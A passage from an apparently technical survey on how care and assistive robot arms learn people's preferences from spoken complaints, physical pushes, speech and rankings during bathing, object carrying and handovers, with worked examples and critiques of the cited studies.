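A popular region gets much less protection. If the forearm is the most popular region, its ratio is 1, and its pain limit of 100 N gives a threshold of 70 N. On Behrens and colleagues' curve, 70 N of slow pressure on the forearm hurts about 37% of men and 60% of women. Madan and colleagues call the factor of 0.7 conservative, but they apply it to a force that already hurts most people. They also don't say whether they use the limits for slow pressure or for impacts. With the impact limit, the forearm's threshold would be 119 N.

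The ratio itself is harder to defend, because the survey asked people where a robot could touch them, and the formula uses their answers to set how hard it may press. Suppose half as many people choose the abdomen as the forearm, the most popular region. Those who left out the abdomen may want no contact there, and those who chose it may be comfortable with firm pressure, but the formula gives everyone the same halved fraction of the pain limit. The ratio also depends on the count for the most popular region, so if more people had chosen the forearm, the threshold for the abdomen would drop even though nobody had changed their mind about the abdomen.

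Matching the two sets of data also takes some guesswork. Behrens and colleagues measured single points and warn that their limits may not hold for whole regions, because sensitivity varies over short distances.

Madan and colleagues need the thresholds only as a first guess, because the robot adjusts them when the person complains. If a threshold is too low, the robot presses more gently than it needs to and may wash less well, but it lowers a threshold that is too high only after causing discomfort or pain.

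### From a complaint to a new ranking

The person corrects the robot by speaking. The system reduces each remark to a body part and a small or large decrease or increase in force. For example, "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease on the abdomen. In a separate test, 11 people felt the robot's arm against their own arm or abdomen and gave feedback either in words like these or as a change in newtons. Ten preferred words, and participants found words significantly less demanding. The system still has to convert phrases like "a bit" into newtons.

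After a complaint, the robot updates the threshold for that body part and moves to a safe position away from the person. It then creates a digital twin, a simulation of the robot and the person in their positions at the time of the complaint. It tries different rankings of the body parts there until it settles on one, then resumes washing. Testing rankings on the person would be risky, because moving one body part up the list leaves the robot less freedom to limit the force on the others, and some of the rankings it tries will be bad.

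The robot searches for the ranking with a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that observes a situation, chooses an option and receives a reward for that option only. It has to balance options that have worked well against options it knows little about. Madan and colleagues adapt a standard version called LinUCB, which gives each option the score

$$\hat\theta^\top z + \alpha \sqrt{z^\top A^{-1} z}$$

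The first term is the expected reward, calculated from the list $z$, which describes the situation, and the weights learned so far, $\hat\theta$. The second term is larger when the algorithm has little experience of similar situations. $A$ records that experience, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the algorithm is pushed to explore less familiar situations.

Seven body parts have 5,040 possible orders, too many to test one by one. The algorithm instead fills the list from the top. It scores all seven for first place, then the remaining six for second place, and so on, which takes 28 scores. The situation $z$ includes the force on each body part, the sponge's distance from its target and the places already filled. This lets the algorithm learn, for example, that putting the abdomen first makes the shoulder harder to protect. (As printed, the procedure uses the same weights and the same $z$ for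 every candidate for a given place, so all of them would tie. The software presumably keeps separate weights for each body part, as LinUCB does.)

A ranking of body parts gets a higher reward if it correctly ranks the one the person complained about, and a lower reward if any force exceeds its threshold.

A controller then turns the ranking into movement. Each objective $j$, such as easing the force on the abdomen, calls for certain torques $\tau_j$ at the joints, and the controller adds them up as

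$$\tau = \sum_j N_j\, \tau_j$$

where $N_j$ removes whatever part of $\tau_j$ would disturb a higher-ranked objective. For the top objective, $N_j$ removes nothing. The second can use only movements that leave the top one unaffected, like the elbow that swings while the palm stays flat, and the third can use only what remains after both. By the bottom of the list there may be no movement left.

As printed, the rule for easing a force sets the arm's acceleration to $-K(f - f^{\max})$, where $K$ is a positive constant and $f^{\max}$ is the most force the person will accept. The arm backs away when the force $f$ is above this comfort threshold, but when the force is below it, the arm presses harder until the force reaches the threshold. The score $J_b$ does not reward pressing harder, so the actual software may switch the rule off below the threshold.

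### Ranking compared with weighting

Ranking differs most from Assistive Gym's weighted penalties when no movement satisfies all of the thresholds. In the invented example, the abdomen and shoulder share 30 N of force. If their thresholds are 10 N and 15 N, which total only 25 N, at least one contact must exceed its threshold.

| Rule | Abdomen | Shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Abdomen ranked first | 10 N | 20 N |
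| Shoulder ranked first | 15 N | 15 N |
| Squared excess, equal weights | 12.5 N | 17.5 N |
| Squared excess, abdomen weighted 4 to 1 | 11 N | 19 N |

Ranking puts all 5 N of excess force on one body part, while weighting splits it between two. A person with fresh abdominal stitches would want the ranking, but someone with no particular sore spot might well prefer 2.5 N too much in two places to 5 N too much in one.

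Ranking requires the person to show only which contact matters more, and few people could say how much more. It also stops task reward from offsetting discomfort. If the abdomen ranks above the sponge's path, the robot will not press too hard on the abdomen to wash better. But if the abdomen also ranks strictly above the shoulder, the robot will add any amount of force on the shoulder to remove the last 0.1 N of excess force from the abdomen. Thresholds limit this because the robot gains nothing from reducing the force on the abdomen further once it is within the threshold.

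The rank of washing in the robot's list of priorities is the most important choice for the gap between task reward and human reward. If washing comes first, a seven-jointed arm has only one degree of freedom left for managing all its contacts. The robot may protect the person fully without getting them clean if washing comes last. Madan and colleagues' formal definition ranks the sponge's path along with the forces, but the version they run ranks only body parts, and they don't specify where the path goes.

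Ranking the objectives also can't find a better path, because the robot follows one that an operator created beforehand by steering the arm by remote control. If the person's abdomen is sore, the best option may be to wash the far arm from the other side of the bed, but no order of the objectives would make the robot do that.

### Results in simulation

Madan and colleagues began with a simplified test in which two to four spheres, each standing for a body part, pushed against a stationary arm. They compared their method with ordinary LinUCB, which scores each body part separately and sorts the scores. With two spheres, LinUCB did about as well as their method. With three or four, it needed more feedback than theirs to find the right order, as one would expect if the contacts affect one another.

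They then simulated an arm on a wheelchair washing a person in a hospital bed. The arm followed four paths and touched seven body regions for each of three simulated people with different preferences. One baseline kept a fixed ranking of body parts from the survey. Another started from the same ranking but moved body parts up whenever the arm exceeded their thresholds, with the largest excess first. The new method exceeded the thresholds significantly less often than either baseline. The fixed ranking sometimes finished sooner but was less comfortable.

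These results show that the robot can learn preferences of the kind the researchers assumed. The simulated people complained when a force exceeded their thresholds, and the researchers counted the moments when forces exceeded those same thresholds. They also counted each moment equally, whether the force was 0.1 N or 20 N over the threshold.

Both baselines use rankings, so the comparison doesn't show whether ranking is better than weighting. In another test, a whole-arm controller from 2013 exceeded the thresholds about three times as often as the new method, but the two also differ in ways other than ranking. Reinforcement learning that adjusted an existing controller had not reduced the excess forces after 20 minutes of training.

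The digital twin doesn't have to be exact. When the researchers made its shapes fit only 75% as well, the robot needed about 12% more feedback. Learning a new ranking with the twin took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the estimates improved.

### Eight people and some ground coffee

In the final study, eight people with no visible mobility limitations lay still, as if unable to move, while a real robot arm wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs. Each person tried the new method and the baseline that moves the worst excess to the top, and seven of the eight preferred the new method. If people were equally likely to prefer either method, at least seven of eight would prefer the new one about 3.5% of the time.

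| Average rating out of 5 | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The two methods differed most in how well the robot cleaned. Comfort rose by only 0.17, partly because the baseline was already near the top of the scale. The averages and spread of the ratings are consistent with 17 ratings of each method, in which case the comfort ratings differ by a total of three points. People may have preferred the new method mainly because it got the coffee off. One participant said that both methods got stuck at first but the new one "did pretty well on the second attempt".

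The study provides evidence that a robot can limit its forces without washing less well. It provides little evidence that people felt more comfortable, and none about people who need help with washing. These people may have more fragile skin, and many could not move out of the way if the robot made a mistake.

### Stated and felt comfort

Madan and colleagues argue that a robot should not rely on preferences people state beforehand, because these can differ from what feels comfortable during real contact. Someone who ticks "upper arm" on a body map has not felt how the robot's arm approaches, how fast it moves, whether it drags on the skin or how long it stays. Their preferences may also change with posture, clothing or tiredness.

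The argument is plausible, but their studies do not test it. The 98 people who filled in the survey never felt the robot, and the eight who felt it gave comfort ratings in a different study. To measure the difference, the researchers would have to ask people where and how firmly the robot may touch them, have the robot touch them that way, and then ask again. If the answers shifted in a consistent direction, the researchers could correct the starting thresholds for everyone. If the direction varied from person to person, the robot would have to learn from each person, as Madan and colleagues propose.

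Complaints during the bath reflect felt comfort more closely than a survey does, but they miss some discomfort. Each complaint makes the robot withdraw and pause for up to about a minute while the person lies wet. Someone who wants the bath to be over may decide not to mention a slightly sore shoulder, and the robot would then keep a force threshold that is too high. The more often the person has to choose between speaking up and finishing sooner, the less reliable their silence is as a sign of comfort. Silence is also unreliable in people who cannot speak clearly, many of whom could not push the arm away either.

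## Correcting a robot arm by pushing it

A person can also object to what a robot arm is doing by pushing it, without having to find words or estimate a force in newtons. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes an arm that carries someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug so high that it would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down. Both paths get the mug to the table, but the robot's reward doesn't include the person's preference for the lower one.

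### Why the arm springs back

Robots that work close to people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring with a damper. The controller compares the current joint positions $q$ with the planned positions $q_R$ and applies the torque

$$u_R = K(q_R - q) + B(\dot q_R - \dot q)$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring, $B$ is the strength of the damping and the dots stand for speeds. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which makes it safer to touch. But the push does not change the plan, so the spring pulls the arm back to the old path as soon as the person lets go.

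Suppose the spring pulls back with 200 N for every metre the arm is off its path. Someone who wants the mug 10 cm lower has to push with 20 N until the mug reaches the table, and then do the same with the next mug. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, like an accidental bump.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. They write the person's reward for a trajectory $\xi$ as $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ contains the features summed along the trajectory and $w$ contains the weights the person gives them. The person knows $w$, but the robot has only an estimate, $\hat w$. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, a one-agent version of the model that Qin and colleagues used for feeding.

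In the exact version of the model, the person is noisily rational about the reward that a push leads to, assuming that the robot does everything right afterwards. Computing this for every possible set of weights takes too long while an arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore convert the push into a whole trajectory that the person seems to want:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned trajectory and $U_H$ is the push, which is zero at every moment except the current one. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given push bends the trajectory, and the matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the bend smoothly over neighbouring points.

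The probability of this deformed trajectory, given the weights, is

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \Phi(\xi_H) - c\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}}{\int e^{\,w \cdot \Phi(\xi) - c\lVert \xi - \xi_R \rVert^2} d\xi} \approx e^{\,w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)) - c\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

The term with $c$ accounts for effort, since people avoid large pushes. The integral covers every trajectory the person could have suggested. The approximation replaces this integral with the value of the robot's own plan, leaving out a constant factor. The approximation is reasonable while the robot's plan is close to the best one.

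The robot also starts with a prior, a bell curve of variance $\alpha$ around its initial estimate $\hat w_0$. The most probable weights after several pushes are the ones that maximise

$$w \cdot \sum \bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr) - \frac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert w - \hat w_0 \rVert^2$$

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on $w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives an update that the robot can make one push at a time:

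$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\bigl(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\bigr)$$

The robot raises a feature's weight if the push bends the trajectory towards more of that feature, and lowers it if the push bends the trajectory towards less. The update uses the difference between what the person suggested and what the robot was about to do, because the approximation kept a stand-in for the denominator, which Qin and colleagues' formula leaves out.

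### One update with two features

Suppose the path has five points between a fixed start and end, each 50 cm above the table and 60 cm from the person. The robot's two features are the total height of the five points and their total distance from the person, and both weights start at zero. The person pushes the middle point down 10 cm and accidentally pulls it 3 cm towards themselves.

With a standard matrix that keeps accelerations small, the two points next to the middle one move 77% as far as it does, and the outer two move 35% as far. The five points drop by 3.5, 7.7, 10, 7.7 and 3.5 cm, or about 32 cm in total. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the update is as follows.

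| | Height | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | 2.50 m | 3.00 m |
| Deformed trajectory | 2.18 m | 2.90 m |
| Difference | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| New weight | −0.16 | −0.05 |

The robot then plans again. Suppose it also loses reward equal to the square of each point's distance, in metres, from the original path. Lowering a point by $d$ metres gains $0.16d$ and loses $d^2$, so the best amount to lower it is 8 cm. The robot carries the mug 8 cm lower at all five points, including the two that the push barely moved, and the person can let go. Although the person didn't ask for it, the robot also carries the mug about 2.4 cm closer to them.

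The example treats the push as one update. The real robot updates its weights at every time step while the person is pushing, so a longer push changes them more, and the person can stop when the path looks right. When nobody is pushing, the difference is zero and the weights don't change. The robot therefore learns nothing from a person who watches contentedly, although under Jeon and colleagues' account of implicit choices, the lack of a push would be evidence that the robot is doing well.

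A simpler robot could follow the deformed trajectory without learning any weights. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) found in simulation that updating the weights worked better. In the same simulations, the weight update performed almost as well as a much slower calculation of the best response to the pushes. Learned weights also carry over to other objects, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to a second.

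### The user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update on a Jaco arm with ten people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and began each with a mistake: tilting the cup, carrying it too high above the table, or moving it over a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. The researchers showed participants the desired trajectory beforehand and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

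People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for significantly less time, and the arm's path was significantly closer to the desired one. They also rated the two robots on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Impedance control only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
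| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

Only the differences in the first three rows are significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. A learning robot is harder to understand than a spring because the person pushing it cannot see which weight they are changing.

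The comparison favours the learning robot, since the other robot had no way to meet the preference once people let go. The researchers also chose the preferences, so the study shows that people can pass on a preference they have been shown, which may be easier than working out their own during a 15-second movement. The measure of path quality counted only the feature that needed correcting. If a push to lower the cup had also brought it closer to the person, as in the invented example, the measure would not have included that change in distance.

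### When one push changes several features

An arm with seven joints is hard to steer by hand, and a push rarely changes only one feature. Under the basic update, the robot learns from every side effect as if the person had intended it, which Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. To prevent this, they assume that each push concerns one feature and update only the weight of the feature most closely related to the push. In the invented example, that feature is height. Its weight falls to −0.16 while the weight on distance stays at zero, so the robot lowers the mug without bringing it closer.

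In a second user study on the Jaco, they compared this rule with updating all the features, and they present it as a way to reduce unintended learning. The rule could still update the wrong feature. If someone twists the mug upright and drags the whole arm down in the process, height may change more than tilt. A person who wants the mug both lower and farther away also has to push at least twice. The basic update treats such pushes as independent evidence, while *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from how they are connected.

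### When the preference is not on the list

Choosing the right feature doesn't help if the robot's list lacks the one the person cares about. Suppose the list contains only height and distance, and the person twists the cup upright. If neither feature changes, the update is zero and the robot goes back to tilting the cup. If the twist also lifts the arm by 5 cm, the robot infers that the person wants the cup higher.

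The robot can detect this problem by checking whether its features explain the push. Pushing takes effort, so a noisily rational person does it only if they expect to gain something. If no plausible weights make the deformed trajectory much better than the planned one, either the person pushed at random or the robot's list of features is incomplete. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) credit Bobu and colleagues (2020) with a similar method that estimates how confident the robot should be that its current model can explain a correction. When confidence is low, the robot could leave its weights unchanged and ask for help.

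The robot then has to learn the missing feature. In feature expansive reward learning (FERL), a person guides the arm through demonstrations of that feature alone. For tilt, they might start with the cup on its side and slowly bring it upright. The robot learns a function that describes how the feature changes, adds it to its list of features and goes back to learning weights.

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks to score the robot's states directly, without a list of features. When a person corrects part of a movement, the networks learn to score the corrected part above both the original and a set of slightly bent copies of the correction. They learn from a full demonstration in the same way, and if the person ranks several attempts, the networks learn to score the attempts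 in that order.

They compared their method with FERL and with coactive learning, which assumes that the list of features is complete. Ten simulated people taught a real UR10 arm to reach a goal while staying close to a table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. The results table compares the networks with the other two methods.

| What the robot knew | Table | Laptop | Cup |
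|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | No significant difference | Worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| Neither feature | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The list of features therefore helps when it is correct but does harm when it is incomplete. When the list contained only the distance to the goal, a robot using coactive learning treated every push as information about the goal.

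FERL's poor results are less certain because researchers with a competing method ran the test. Mehta and Losey say in one place that FERL received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature, but in another that it tried to learn the feature from the first four interactions. The simulated people also gave corrections that optimised the true reward, but a real person's push may be so clumsy that some of the bent copies are better than it. The networks would still learn to prefer the original.

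### Combining demonstrations, corrections and rankings

A demonstration gives the outline of a task, a correction adjusts one part of the movement, and a ranking shows which of several attempts is better. Mehta and Losey use their networks to combine all three. The robot chooses which attempts to ask the person to compare based on disagreement between three networks, much as in Liu and Chen's method.

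In a simulation with 15 simulated people and a Franka arm, the robot learned better from two inputs of each type than from six inputs of one type or six split evenly between two types. It did about as well as with a method given all the relevant features in advance.

They then asked 15 real people, with an average age of 25, to teach a Franka arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, or scooping and pouring. Each person taught their task with four methods, giving six inputs per method. When the robot had to keep away from the person, the combined method came significantly closer to the intended behaviour than all three other methods. In the other two tasks, it came significantly closer than two of the three. People rated it the best learner but did not find it significantly easier to teach. The other methods all learned mainly from demonstrations,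 or from demonstrations and rankings, so the study does not show how much real people gain by adding demonstrations and rankings to pushes.

### Preferences about speed

Bajcsy and colleagues say that preferences about timing would need a different way of working out the intended trajectory. This is because their formula for the deformed trajectory keeps the start, the end and the total time fixed. If someone pushes the arm forwards along its path to hurry it up, only the middle points move ahead. The arm speeds up before the push and slows down after it, so its average speed does not change.

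*An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning with Separated Path and Velocity Preferences* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns path and speed preferences separately. The person guides the arm through a complete movement, and can show the path in one demonstration and the speed in another. The robot updates its weights with the same rule as before, using the demonstration in place of the deformed trajectory. It plans the path first and then the speed along it.

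Planning the robot's path and speed together led to unintended behavior. When the robot was rewarded for moving fast, it took a longer path to keep moving fast. When it was rewarded at every time step for being in a certain region, it slowed down there to collect more reward.

Fourteen people aged 23 to 36 used the method to teach a Franka arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. They chose their own preferences at first, unlike the participants in Bajcsy and colleagues' study. Most wanted a constant medium speed, but at least one wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there. After one demonstration, most were satisfied with how the robot applied their preferences to new start, goal and obstacle positions. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the arm.

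In a second experiment, the researchers specified three path preferences, and people rated the learned path above two decoys that each violated one of them. Neither experiment compared the method with another learning robot. The robot cannot learn speed during a movement, because it needs a complete demonstration and then up to two minutes of planning. If it carries hot coffee too fast, it can learn to slow down only for the next cup.

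### Adding speech to the push

If a push lowers the mug and also brings it closer, saying "lower" would tell the robot which change the person meant. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two signals. One call to a large language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. A second call suggests a change $s_i$ to the weight of each feature $i$ and gives a confidence in that suggestion. The update is

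$$\hat w_i^{\text{new}} = \hat w_i^{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_i^2\, \Delta\Phi_i + s_i}{\Lambda_i \sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in the feature caused by the push. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is small when the language model is confident, and $\Lambda_i$ is large when the remark does not concern feature $i$, which holds that weight in place.

In the invented mug example, suppose the model outputs $s = -0.2$ for height with high confidence, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\Lambda = 2$. The weight on height falls by 0.19, mostly because of the speech. For distance, which the person did not mention, $s = 0$, $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\Lambda = 200$, so the accidental pull towards the person changes that weight by only 0.0005. If the person had said something vague, such as "careful", $\sigma^2$ for height would be large too, and the push would determine the size of the change.

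Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. In one task an arm had to avoid a block on the way to its goal, and in another a car had to avoid a traffic cone and a puddle. The table gives the error in the learned weights, where "physical input" means a correction to the arm's motion or the car's steering.

| What the robot learned from | Arm | Car, cone and puddle |
|---|---|---|
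| Physical input only | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Physical input, limited to the features mentioned | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| Physical input and speech | 0.044 | 0.076 |

Limiting the update to the right features halved the error for the car but barely changed it for the arm. Identifying the feature the person meant is therefore not always enough, and the robot may also need information about how much to change its weight. The abstract reports a reduction of over 70% across the arm and driving simulations, but the arm figures give a 56% reduction compared with physical input alone. The error measure rescales the weights before comparing them, so it covers their proportions but not their overall strength, which a feeding robot also needs.

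Twelve expert users then spoke while correcting a Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moves in three dimensions. The robot again learned more accurate weights with speech than without it. In the main study, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. They ranked the combined method above both physical input alone and a version that left the physical input out of the update. They also found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than physical input alone, but not significantly easier to use. Some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which did not match any feature, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

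Nobody pushed an arm by hand in any of these tests. The processing is also slow for use with pushes, because recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark takes roughly 3 to 6 seconds, which is up to 40% of the 15-second movements in Bajcsy and colleagues' study.

### What the timing of a correction adds

The 2017 update uses the push but not the period before it, when the person chose not to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald use both. They assume that the person finds the robot's behaviour steadily worse until stepping in, so each moment before the correction is better than the next. They also assume that the corrected movement is better at each moment than the one the robot had planned. They train a neural network to score behaviour in a way that matches these comparisons.

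They tested this on 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a Kinova arm during pick-and-place tasks. Comparisons from after the intervention worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while comparisons from before it worked well for predicting when the person would step in. The average timing error during tuning was about 0.9 seconds with the earlier comparisons and 1.2 seconds with the later ones. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

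Neural networks did far better than weighted sums of features at inferring the goal, which suggests that the weighted sums in most of the methods above are too simple for some corrections. But the goal is part of the task, so we can learn little from this result about preferences for height or speed. Wang and Fitzgerald worked only with recorded data and have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot. If a robot could predict a correction a second ahead, it could slow down or ask before the person had to push.

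### People who cannot push

Many people who need a robot to feed or wash them cannot push its arm away. Bajcsy and colleagues tested young adults with technical backgrounds, and neither they nor Avaei and colleagues report including anyone with a motor impairment.

A weak push also teaches the robot less. In the invented example, half the force bends the path half as far, so the weight on height falls by 0.08 instead of 0.16 and the mug comes down 4 cm instead of 8. But pushing is harder for someone with weak muscles, so the same small push may express a stronger preference. The model includes a term for the effort of pushing, but it drops out before the update. An engineer could raise $\mu$ so that small pushes bend the path further, but that would also amplify a tremor. A tremor that shakes the arm equally in both directions would mostly cancel out over time, while one that pulls it to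 one side would look like a preference. Slow movement can also mislead methods that use timing. If someone needs three seconds to reach the arm, the robot may place the mistake three seconds too late.

Care tasks add a difficulty even for people who can push the robot, because some of the forces it senses aren't corrections. A bathing robot that rests its forearm on someone's abdomen senses the abdomen pushing back, and a feeding robot senses the person's bite. The robot would have to separate these forces from deliberate pushes before updating any weights, whereas in the mug tasks it could treat any contact as a correction.

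A caregiver could push the arm instead, but the robot would then learn what the caregiver thinks the person wants. Speech is another option, and Madan and colleagues' bathing robot already turns spoken complaints into new force limits. But the results for *QuickLAP* do not show that speech can replace pushing for path preferences. Its "language only" version still gave the language model a description of how the physical correction had changed the features. Performance dropped without that description, and Abi Nader and colleagues leave corrections by speech alone to future work. They also show that the physical correction can be made with a controller on a desk, which may suit someone who can move a hand but not a robot arm.

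Ranking two attempts requires only a yes or no, which a person could give with a switch or a glance. But in Mehta and Losey's simulation, a robot that received six rankings ended further from the intended behaviour than one that received six corrections. More rankings might bring the robot as close, but the person would have to sit through more attempts they dislike.

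## Speed and smoothness when a robot hands over an object

A robot can almost always hand someone a bottle successfully if engineers fix the object and the grip in advance. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (Calvert, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reports one failure in 385 handovers, when a participant used the wrong hand. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (Gupte, Suissa and Edan, 2023) reports a success rate of 99.5%. The task reward is then almost the same for every handover, so nearly all the variation in human reward comes from the preference reward. If the robot knows what the person wants, it can satisfy them with almost no loss of task reward, as in the tied version of the invented spoon example.

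The robot can vary its speed, its path, where it stops, which way the object faces, where it grips the object and how hard the person has to pull before it lets go. It can also vary its jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which is high when an arm starts or stops abruptly.

### Smoothness that people see and smoothness they feel

For a movement $r(t)$ that lasts $T$ seconds, Calvert and colleagues measure smoothness by adding up the squared jerk:

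$$S = \int_0^T \dddot r(t)^2\, dt$$

A lower $S$ means a smoother movement. The smoothest way to cover a distance $D$ from rest to rest in time $T$ is a straight line, with the speed rising and falling in a bell shape, for which $S = 720\,D^2/T^5$. Halving the time multiplies this minimum by 32, so an experiment on smoothness has to keep the duration fixed.

Calvert and colleagues compared four handover paths with 32 people and a Franka arm. The arm followed a straight minimum-jerk path, one of two curved versions that time the vertical and horizontal movements separately, or an ellipse fitted to human handovers. Each movement took four seconds. Ratings did not differ significantly between paths on any of ten questions, which covered safety, trust, naturalness and comfort, and many people could not tell the paths apart.

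All four paths were smooth, so the result does not show that people would accept a jerky one. The arm was also slow. On average, people began reaching 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after it set off, when it had already arrived. They were mostly waiting for it to stop, so they had little reason to respond to the shape of its path. A handover between two people takes about 1.2 seconds, and the path may matter more at that speed.

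*Model Predictive Control for Fluid Human-to-Robot Handovers* (2022) covers the opposite case, where a person hands an object to the robot. The new controller reduced measured jerk, but half the users found the older system more natural.

Jerk seems to matter more once the person and the robot are both holding the object. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016), a robot learned from people's feedback how to hand over a bottle. When the person was moving, the preferred settings made the arm less stiff and the grip firmer, and the person felt less force and jerk through the bottle.

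### Which handovers people choose

Gupte and colleagues let people choose a robot's handover settings the way an optician tests eyesight. A Sawyer arm hands over an object twice with one setting changed, and the person says which handover they prefer. The first pair uses the lowest and highest values. The robot then demonstrates the current favourite and a new value, and repeats this until the two values are less than one step apart or the person has picked the same value four times in a row. It then moves on to the next setting.

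Thirty people aged 19 to 38 tuned five settings of a robot's handover. They then tried to tell their tuned handover from one with a single setting changed by one or two steps. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Setting | Range | What people tended to choose | Recognised their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 to 0.8 m/s | Faster than the middle | 75% |
| Distance from the robot | 0.8 to 1.0 m | Closer to themselves than the middle, but not too close | 53% (all positions) |
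| Side | 20 cm left or right | The centre (22 of 30) | |
| Height | 15 to 35 cm | Lower than the middle | |
| Pull needed for release | 13 to 23 N | Lighter than the middle | 58% |

People noticed when the robot's speed was wrong by 0.1 or 0.2 m/s, but were close to guessing about whether it had stopped a few centimetres from the place they had chosen. A robot that gets the position roughly right therefore probably loses little human reward.

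The 30 people chose different combinations of settings, using much of the available range. The eight who moved the handover to one side all chose the side of their dominant hand. Many said they would have liked a lighter pull than 13 N, the lowest the robot allowed, so the averages partly reflect the ranges that Gupte and colleagues set. The order of tuning could also have affected the results, because people chose the arm's speed before choosing how close it came, and could not go back and slow it down after bringing it closer.

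### Coefficiency

Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find people's preferences without asking any questions. They took the idea of coefficiency from research on pairs of people, who tend to choose actions that are efficient for the pair as a whole. Their robot scores each handover by

$$C = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(C_{\text{cognitive}} + C_{\text{physical}} + C_{\text{energy}}\right)$$

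where each part runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

The cognitive part is $\tfrac12[(1-\tau) + \bar\Lambda]$. $\tau$ is the time between the robot starting to move and the person starting to move, divided by the duration of the robot's movement. $\bar\Lambda$ is the average of the person's attention score, which is 1 while their head points towards the object and falls to 0 as their head turns away. Lagomarsino and colleagues based this formula on an earlier study in which people gave higher ratings to robots they had watched closely and moved in time with.

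The physical part measures how far the person's joints are from the ends of their range:

$$\zeta = \frac{2 \times \text{distance to the nearer limit}}{\text{full range}}$$

A joint's score runs from 0 at its limit to 1 in the middle of its range. The robot takes the score for the worst direction of movement at the wrist and at the elbow, averages the two scores, and keeps the lowest average from the handover.

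The energy part is 1 minus the ratio of the robot's energy use to the highest energy use among the available handovers. Energy use is torque times speed, summed over the robot's joints and over time.

Suppose that in an eight-second handover, the person starts moving after four seconds and has an average attention of 0.9. The cognitive part is then 0.7. If the elbow scores 0.4 at its worst and the wrist 0.6, the physical part is 0.5. If the robot uses 60% of the maximum energy, the energy part is 0.4 and the total is 0.53. Bringing the mug closer might raise the physical part to 0.8, but if energy use rose to 90% of the maximum, the total would stay at 0.53.

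The robot could choose among 12 handovers, combining three angles of a mug, two distances (30 or 45 cm) and two durations (5 or 8 seconds). It learned with a bandit, as Madan and colleagues' bathing robot does, but without a description of the situation. After trying each option once, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(a) = \hat\mu(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)} \min\left(\tfrac14, V(a)\right)}$$

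where $\hat\mu(a)$ is the option's average score, $N(a)$ is how often the robot has tried it, $t$ is the number of handovers so far and $V(a)$ is an upper estimate of how much its scores vary. The second term encourages exploration, as in LinUCB, and $c = 0.1$ keeps it small.

Twelve people wearing motion-capture suits each took a mug from the robot 50 times and put it under a coffee machine. Afterwards they named the settings they preferred. Their average age was 26, and none had used a robot arm before.

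| Setting | Robot learned the stated preference | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of the mug | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Distance | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Duration | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

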